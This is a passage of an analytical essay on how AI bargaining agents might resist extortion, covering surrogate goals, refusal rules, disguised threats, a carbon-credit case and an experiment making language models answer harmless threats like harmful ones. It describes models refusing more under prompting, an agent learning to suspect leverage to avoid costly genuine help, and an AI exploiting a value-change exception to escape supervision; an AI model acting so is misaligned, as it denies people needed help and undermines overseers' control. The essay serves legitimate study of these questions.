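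A successor that really wants the harm is expensive, though, because it will also press buttons belonging to people who can't pay. If there are ten of those people for every target who pays, the builder spends $5,000 on them to collect $1,000. A successor that enjoys harming only those who have refused it would be cheaper, but an observer would almost certainly realize that such a convenient preference was deliberate. Where paying targets are common, the extra expense may be worthwhile, and people who can't pay are then harmed to make the disguise convincing.

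### Thresholds, patterns and rules that ignore motive

Instead of weighting the harm by *p*, a target could use a fixed threshold, such as ignoring the harm completely if *p* is above 0.5 and counting it in full otherwise. The threatener then needs a better disguise, because the target must see at least even odds that he is innocent, instead of one chance in ten. But with that disguise he can demand almost $10,000, while weighting would limit him to about $5,000.

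The threshold also disadvantages people whose harm is genuine but looks suspicious. Suppose *p* is 0.6 in each of 100 cases, so that 40 are genuine. Refusing to pay in every case saves $100,000 but allows $400,000 of genuine harm.

The carbon scheme had a different kind of threshold, a cap on the ratio of waste to refrigerant for which a plant could earn credits. Waste above that ratio earned nothing. But the CDM Executive Board noted that many plants could control their ratio and reduce it over time. They had little reason to do so while the waste was profitable, and they could still earn more by making more refrigerant, up to the limit on eligible production.

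A target is harder to fool if its rule considers patterns across many cases. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, and each incident is twice as likely if someone is applying leverage as it would be by chance. After one incident *p* rises to 0.67, then to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94. The target would pay $1,000 after three incidents but refuse after four. If each incident threatened $1,000,000 of harm, the target would refuse only after ten. A threatener can stay below these limits by acting through several third parties, unless the target can tell that they work for the same person. Targets who pool their records are more likely to find this out, just as data from many chemical plants revealed more than the records of any single plant could have.

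Motive doesn't matter on the full-weight view, so nobody has to disguise a threat to an agent that holds it. The agent is still vulnerable, because it gives in to open threats too.

A more protective rule that also ignores motive is to pay the other party no more than it would cost them to stop the harm. A builder who would have to spend $3,000 to move his road gets $3,000, and a threatener who can leave the button alone for free gets nothing. Schneider blamed the trouble with HFC-23 on credits worth more than it cost to destroy the gas, and this rule would have removed that profit. But the target has to know the real cost, and a threatener can make stopping expensive on purpose.

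Regulators eventually chose measures that didn't require proof of what a plant's managers had intended, so honest plants were affected as well. PR Newswire's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*, a campaigners' press release, describes new rules that cut credits by two-thirds and a European ban on using them from May 2013.

The suspicion may also have been too broad. Munnings, Leard and Bento compared the credits that projects received with the emissions they prevented. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, regulators under-credited some plants by almost as much as they over-credited others. The projects may therefore have prevented about as much pollution overall as they claimed. Some plants could still have made waste for money, but a ban imposed because of them may have ended an arrangement that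 was good for the climate.

### Seeing leverage where there is none

An agent that may ignore leverage has a reason to find it everywhere. Suppose a harm of $10,000 is entirely genuine, and preventing it would be worthwhile at any price below that. The agent can avoid paying if it convinces itself that *p* is high enough:

| Cost of preventing the harm | Suspicion that justifies refusing |
|---|---|
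| $1,000 | *p* above 0.9 |
| $5,000 | *p* above 0.5 |
| $9,000 | *p* above 0.1 |

The more it costs to help, the less suspicion the agent needs to justify refusing. An agent that wanted to prevent genuine harm would try to estimate *p* accurately. But its principal saves money on every refusal, while other people suffer when the estimate is wrong. If its designers reward it for keeping costs down, it may well learn to suspect leverage in most requests that are expensive to meet.

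Protesters are easy to accuse of creating harm as leverage. A hunger striker deliberately harms herself to influence a government, so by many definitions her suffering is leverage, although the government may also have wronged her. Other people mention a harm to influence the listener but do not deliberately create it. A tenant may say his children will be ill this winter unless the landlord repairs the heating, and a supplier may say she will go bankrupt at the current price. Both are describing what will happen, although the supplier might be exaggerating.

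Harm that follows certain choices isn't always extortion. In the stag hunt, Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper steered its opponent towards cooperation, which roughly tripled the opponent's earnings. An opponent that resisted every attempt to change its behaviour would have kept earning the lower amount.

### Do the other proposals have the same weakness?

An agent with a refusal policy has to recognise a threat before it can refuse it. Christiano makes this point about updateless agents, which resist extortion because they see that giving in attracts more of it. They can't apply this reasoning if they mistake a smear campaign for honest complaints. However, a refuser does less damage than a zero-weight agent when it mistakes an honest request for a threat. If it wrongly refuses the tenant's request as leverage, it still cares about the children and has a reason to send them a heater.

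Surrogate goals don't require the agent to judge anyone's motives, but they attract only threateners who are willing to threaten openly. Nobody makes a brass sphere of a particular size as a by-product, so a threat to make one can't be disguised as an accident. Suppose the agent gives in to half of all open threats, but always pays $1,000 to prevent what looks like an accident. Threatening to make the sphere then earns $500 on average, while a disguised threat to the principal's money earns $1,000. The threatener would choose the disguised threat even if making the sphere cost nothing. In Baumann's model, a disguise would lower the threatener's private costs, but only for harm to the original goal.

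The difficulty also affects attempts to build such agents. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a method that first asks a language model whether a situation contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the method translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for and responds to that. When nobody announces the threat, the model has very little evidence for detecting it. They also point out that a real threat may involve a third party whom a simple surrogate would not affect, which makes it unclear what the equivalent threat would be. They suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would not require judging motive.

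### Finding out why someone does harm

Records kept for another purpose are the most useful. The chemical plants had to report their output to earn credits, and those reports exposed the pattern. A builder's survey dated before he knew about his neighbour's wealth would be better evidence than anything he said afterwards. The survey wouldn't reveal the landowner who had made the other route expensive, so an investigator should also ask who profits from the payment.

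Inspecting another agent's design could expose a threatener that only pretends to want the harm, if people learn to read the goals of trained systems. But a successor built to want the harm would pass this test, so the inspector would also need to know who built it, how they trained it and what they expected to gain.

A target can also test whether the harm continues when it can't earn money. The gaps in the chemical plants' crediting amounted to such a test, which the plants hadn't arranged. A threatener who knows about the test can keep causing harm to look sincere. If the test covers ten incidents that cost him $500 each, he spends $5,000, and he makes a profit if he can then collect more than five payments of $1,000. The victims suffer through all ten incidents. Testing a genuine case also allows harm, since the only way to learn whether the tenant's children will get ill is to leave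 the heating broken.

Hiding the target's actions is sometimes better than trying to work out the motive. A manipulator can punish a refusal only if it finds out about it, whereas a flood does the same damage either way. If harm stops following a company's refusals once outsiders can't see them, someone was probably causing it in response to those refusals. Schelling explains the secret ballot in a similar way. Voters are required to vote in secret so that none of them can prove how they voted. Someone who threatens a voter can't tell whether the threat worked, so he has no reason to make it, and nobody has to work out his motive.

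## Who should build threat resistance into AI systems, how, and when?

An AI agent that bargains for someone can't hide its refusals the way a voter hides a ballot, so somebody has to decide how it will respond to threats. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what was, as far as they knew, the first experiment to build a surrogate goal into working systems. They tried to make language models respond to a harmless threat exactly as they would to a harmful one.

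### An experiment with burning money

In one of their scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay for a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo will spend money spreading rumours about him if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it will burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should advise David to pay equally often in both versions, even though he loses nothing by refusing in the second.

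The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios of this kind and corrected them by hand. They sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario. If a model gave in to the threat of rumours 8 times out of 20, it should also give in to the threat of burning about 8 times. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

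In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. That would have made the surrogate goal trivial to add, since they would have ignored pointless and ordinary threats alike. More surprisingly, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had read very few pointless threats in training. Someone who threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves, for example, probably has some reason to think the listener would mind. The researchers therefore added instructions to ignore silly threats and to give in to very effective ones. The results show how well a model can copy its response to one kind of threat onto another, but not how often it would give in without these instructions.

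They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer the surrogate threat as it would the ordinary one.
- A program carries out the detect-and-translate method described earlier in three separate conversations with the model, one to spot a threat to burn money, one to rewrite it as an ordinary threat and one to respond.
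- The same program uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows nobody will get hurt may be less willing to give in. The last conversation doesn't mention surrogate goals or burning money.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 cases in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. An agent that gave its surrogate goal too much weight might waste effort in such cases, or campaign against artists who burn banknotes.

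| Method | How well responses to the two threats matched | Change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poorly | A little over 5 percentage points |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Poorly | More than 10 |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 |
| Three steps, with or without the fine-tuned rewriter | Nearly as well as fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5, depending on the model |

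The three-step program has few side effects because it passes the original question on unchanged if it finds no threat. The simple prompt had less predictable effects. It lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. It did not lower GPT-4's scores, but GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements about itself. With GPT-3.5, the three-step program produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused so many rewriting requests.

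### How close the match has to be

Oesterheld and colleagues measured mismatch as the average squared difference between the two rates of giving in. An error of 0.001 on that scale means the rates differ by roughly 3 percentage points. In the button case, a gap of that size could be enough to make a threatener go back to threatening real harm.

Suppose the threatener always carries out its threat after a refusal, and the agent gives in to 50% of ordinary threats but only 47% of threats to burn $500. An ordinary threat then earns the threatener $250 on average, and a threat to burn money earns $205. To make the two equally attractive, the burning would have to cost the threatener about $415 instead of $500. Designers could allow such a discount, or have the agent give in to ordinary threats slightly less often. The researchers mention the second option but didn't test it. Under that option,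 a threatener who has never heard of the surrogate goal will still make an ordinary threat, and the agent will refuse more often than its principal wanted.

The scenarios omit a harder case. ScamCo really could spread rumours, so there is always an ordinary threat for the surrogate to replace. But anyone with $500 can burn it, including people who have no way of hurting David. If his agent paid them not to, the surrogate goal would have given strangers a way to threaten him. The rewriting step should catch this, since a stranger's threat doesn't replace an ordinary one, but the model would have to work out what the stranger could otherwise have done, and strangers would have an incentive to claim that they could have hurt David.

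The experiment also had no threatener who had to choose between the two threats, so it is unknown whether one would accept the substitute. The prompts told the models to work only for the user and to ignore other people's preferences. That suits a restaurant owner, but in most of the difficult cases the hostages are people other than the user.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations ago, and newer ones may well be better at recognising pointless threats. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes related tests that DiGiovanni is preparing, which check whether models recommend commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. DiGiovanni plans to start with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between agents and simulated diplomacy. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about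 safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material to read. That was an informal impression, and it doesn't cover how models behave when someone threatens them.

### Values or a wrapper

The three-step program is ordinary software wrapped around a model. It leaves the model's own values unchanged and doesn't make the model care about burning money. Nobody can read the goals of a trained network, which was a problem for the earlier proposals. The wrapper partly avoids this problem because a threatener could read its code. The threatener would still need to know how the model answers the three questions, and that the agent is really running this code.

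A wrapper is also easy to remove. David could delete it as soon as ScamCo agreed to threaten its own banknotes, and ScamCo should anticipate this. Fine-tuning is harder to reverse during a negotiation, but also harder to inspect. The wrapper looks like the better choice if a third party that both sides trust runs it, but a poor one if the principal does.

### Acting early or waiting

One reason to act early is that surrogate goals "arguably" work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, according to DiGiovanni. A company might make such commitments without noticing, for instance by training its agents to hold out for a certain share because that brings in more money. It may also be harder to persuade the other side to join once one side has moved first. A serious conflict could also break out before anyone has installed surrogate goals.

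The argument for waiting, which DiGiovanni gives in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (2026), is that transformative AI systems (ones powerful enough to remake society) will most likely be better placed than people to carry out safe Pareto improvements, partly because they can make more reliable commitments. DiGiovanni even expects them to do so by default. The argument for acting now is that this is likely but not certain, and that the conflicts these improvements would prevent could be catastrophic.

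Waiting also avoids locking in a mistaken value. Suppose resistance that works would prevent $100 million of harm. If waiting carries a 30% chance of losing the option to build it, waiting prevents $70 million of harm on average. Building now prevents the full $100 million unless the designers get it wrong, in which case it prevents nothing and does some damage of its own.

| Chance of losing the option by waiting | Chance of a lasting mistake by building now | Building now is better if the mistake would do less damage than |
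|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $400 million |
| 30% | 10% | $200 million |
| 30% | 20% | $50 million |
| 10% | 10% | never better |

The percentages are invented, and the sums assume that people who wait make no mistakes of their own, but the results still differ between the proposals. If a dislike of brass spheres turns out to be a bad idea, the principal has an eccentric agent and perhaps some strangers asking for money. A mistaken zero-weight rule is worse, because the agent will leave animals in their cages and use resources to stop anyone from correcting it. Building the zero-weight rule early is therefore justified only if there is a much higher chance of losing the option to build it later. A refusal policy falls between the two, because an agent that still cares about the harm has a reason to let people revise the policy.

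Some decisions can wait. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, another of DiGiovanni's 2026 posts, describes agents that make partial commitments early and put off the rest until they know more. An agent might promise only that a successor with a surrogate goal will do its bargaining, and leave the successor to decide what to demand. The surrogate goal would then be in place before anyone commits to a specific demand, which is the order surrogate goals seem to need.

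Delaying is risky, though, because the other side may lock in a high demand in the meantime. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might avoid learning about such commitments until it is ready, much as the mayor could refuse to open videos from criminals, but both sides can do this and end up making commitments without knowing about each other's. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers, who currently make these decisions. Because it has only two agents, it doesn't cover cases where someone harms one target to frighten others.

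### Rules that remove the option by accident

The Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for 2026 is mostly to keep the option of surrogate goals open. Its staff don't ask AI companies to install them now. DiGiovanni explains that asking companies to keep the option open is less controversial than asking them to use it, and wants to offer them a short checklist of decisions that might remove it. The Center also plans to test current models and prepare to hand some of the research to AI systems. According to the *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*, it also meant to turn its ideas for AI companies into concrete proposals during the year.

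DiGiovanni's main example is a sensible-sounding safety rule that could prevent an AI from ever adopting a surrogate goal. Developers worried about misalignment, which means an AI pursuing goals they didn't intend, might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then kills all humans, the surviving AI can't get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. Threats against it will still target whatever people taught it to care about, which could include surviving animals or digital minds. DiGiovanni would add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

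That seems too optimistic, because the exception relies on the AI to judge both that a change is only a surrogate goal and that nobody can be reached. An AI that wanted to escape supervision would have a motive to reach both conclusions. A rule with no exceptions is much easier to check. Developers could keep most of the benefit by approving one surrogate goal in advance, so that the AI would have to judge only whether anyone could be reached.

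The ban would also block less than the example suggests. A wrapper doesn't change the model's values, so a rule about values wouldn't forbid it, although a rule against the AI altering its own software might.

DiGiovanni accepts that trying to stop AI systems from ruling out surrogate goals could have large and harmful effects on the rest of their behaviour, so DiGiovanni wants to correct narrow mistakes in reasoning instead of reshaping how models bargain. For example, a model trained to be wary of every irreversible commitment might hesitate over a refusal policy that would have protected its user.

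### Developers

A developer can decide for many agents at once whether they will resist threats. In the example of twenty targets, a threatener that punishes every refusal loses money once fourteen of them refuse. A company whose model bargains for fourteen of the twenty could make the threats unprofitable with one decision, whereas fourteen separate users would each be tempted to leave the refusing to others. But copies of a model share its faults. A threatener can buy access to the same model and practise on it as often as it likes. If it finds wording that works, it can use that wording on all fourteen.

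The company would bear little of the harm if threateners carried out their threats. Its customers would lose their money, and hostages who had never heard of the company might lose their lives. A blanket refusal would also bind a parent whose child had been kidnapped. The prompts Oesterheld and colleagues gave their models include a parent paying a $50,000 ransom as an example of a reasonable concession, and most customers would surely agree. But if the parent can overrule the agent, the kidnapper will threaten the parent instead.

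Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and these could include a policy on threats. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is the final authority on the company's intentions for its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It consists largely of broad principles, with a few hard constraints, as the legal scholar Yuval Shany observes in an article quoted in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A hard constraint against giving in to threats would discourage a threatener from trying, while a principle that asks the model to weigh the circumstances would leave room to influence its decision. Deterrence therefore requires a hard constraint, even though the full-weight view requires a principle of this kind.

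A document like this is limited evidence of what an agent will do. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may not always match it, and that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Someone dealing with one of those specialised models can't predict its response from the public document.

Shany also notes that the document generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and of the businesses that deploy Claude. That ranking would be awkward under extortion, because a threatener could demand something from the company and aim the harm at its users. A model that followed the ranking would then protect the company rather than the users.

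### Users, governments and later deliberation

When a threatened harm would fall on the user, the user has the best claim to decide whether the AI system should resist the threat. One user may prefer to risk losing $10,000, while another may prefer to pay the threatener $1,000 to avoid that risk. Users have a much weaker claim when the threat is against someone else, because a user who cares only about money would choose an agent that never gives in to threats against strangers.

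Users also affect one another. *AI Mediators* (2026) treats the design of agents as a separate game that the people behind the agents play before the agents meet, and it proposes mediators to help at this stage. For instance, a mediator might collect promises to refuse and bring them into force only once fourteen of the twenty targets have signed, so that nobody has to refuse alone.

Governments could go further and require every agent sold in a country to follow the same policy. They already ban some public bodies from paying ransoms, and unlike a developer, they can tax the people a refusal policy protects and compensate the families of those who die under it. But foreign hostages and animals can't vote, so a legislature could easily adopt a rule that mainly harmed them. A state may also be the target of a threat or the one making it. The record on kidnapping suggests that governments do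 more good by catching the people who make threats, which doesn't require them to decide what values AI systems should have.

The last option is to leave the decision to people who will know more, perhaps with advice from AI systems. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay that Forethought published in August 2025, recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto a single path. That reasoning favours putting off a permanent rule that some suffering counts for nothing. A later body could also appoint someone to speak for hostages, since developers and users have little reason to do so. But the delay would harm anyone a threatener hurts in the meantime, rather than the people deliberating. Early commitments might also have removed the option by then, leaving nothing to decide.

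The choice could depend largely on who is at risk. A user can reasonably choose a policy for threats to their own property and change it later. Letting anyone set *w* to 0 for other beings is harder to justify on present evidence, and a developer's wish to save its customers money is a particularly poor reason to allow it.

### Telling threateners without teaching them

A policy deters only people who know about it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that learning about threats can make them more likely, and announcing that an agent resists extortion also tells readers that somebody expects extortion to be profitable.

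Suppose ten people threaten an agent that has kept quiet about its policy of refusing threats. It refuses, and three of them carry out their threats. Announcing the policy would bring the idea of threatening the agent to the attention of a hundred people. If only two of them doubt that the agent means it and threaten it anyway, the same rate of execution gives an average of 0.6 executed threats, so the announcement helps. If twenty do, the average is six, and silence would have been better. The break-even point is ten. Publicity is therefore most useful once an agent can prove its policy, which today's agents mostly can't do. This is a reason to delay the announcement, but it conflicts with the argument for adopting surrogate goals early, because a surrogate goal attracts no threats if nobody has heard of it.

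Some details help attackers more than others. If a company announced that its agents refuse every demand unless the harm would exceed $100,000, attackers would soon threaten $101,000 in harm. Conitzer and colleagues reach a related result in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026). They model a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice and can work out or find out more than the other two. They prove that there is a fundamental trade-off in giving advice that helps the defender when the attacker can read it too. Their game isn't about extortion, and it doesn't fit a plain statement that an agent never pays very well, because the defender wants the attacker to read that statement. The result applies better to the reasoning behind the policy, such as a list of the harms that would hurt the user most.

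An agent could instead prove its policy privately, through a server that both sides trust. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes such channels. Only the threatener would learn that the agent won't give in. But the proof arrives only once the two are in contact, and by then the threatener may have bought the means to carry out the threat.

Published text is also hard to withdraw. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that discussion of Anthropic's document will spread through the data used to train later models, including other companies' models, and that nobody can cleanly filter it out. This helps a policy of refusal, since future AI threateners would have read about it. It is a drawback for DiGiovanni's suggestion that companies put good material on safe Pareto improvements into training data, because explaining how to deflect a threat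 requires explaining how the threat works. And if a company published the harms that its agents would make concessions to prevent, then changed its mind, it could change its own agents but not what other companies' models had already learned.
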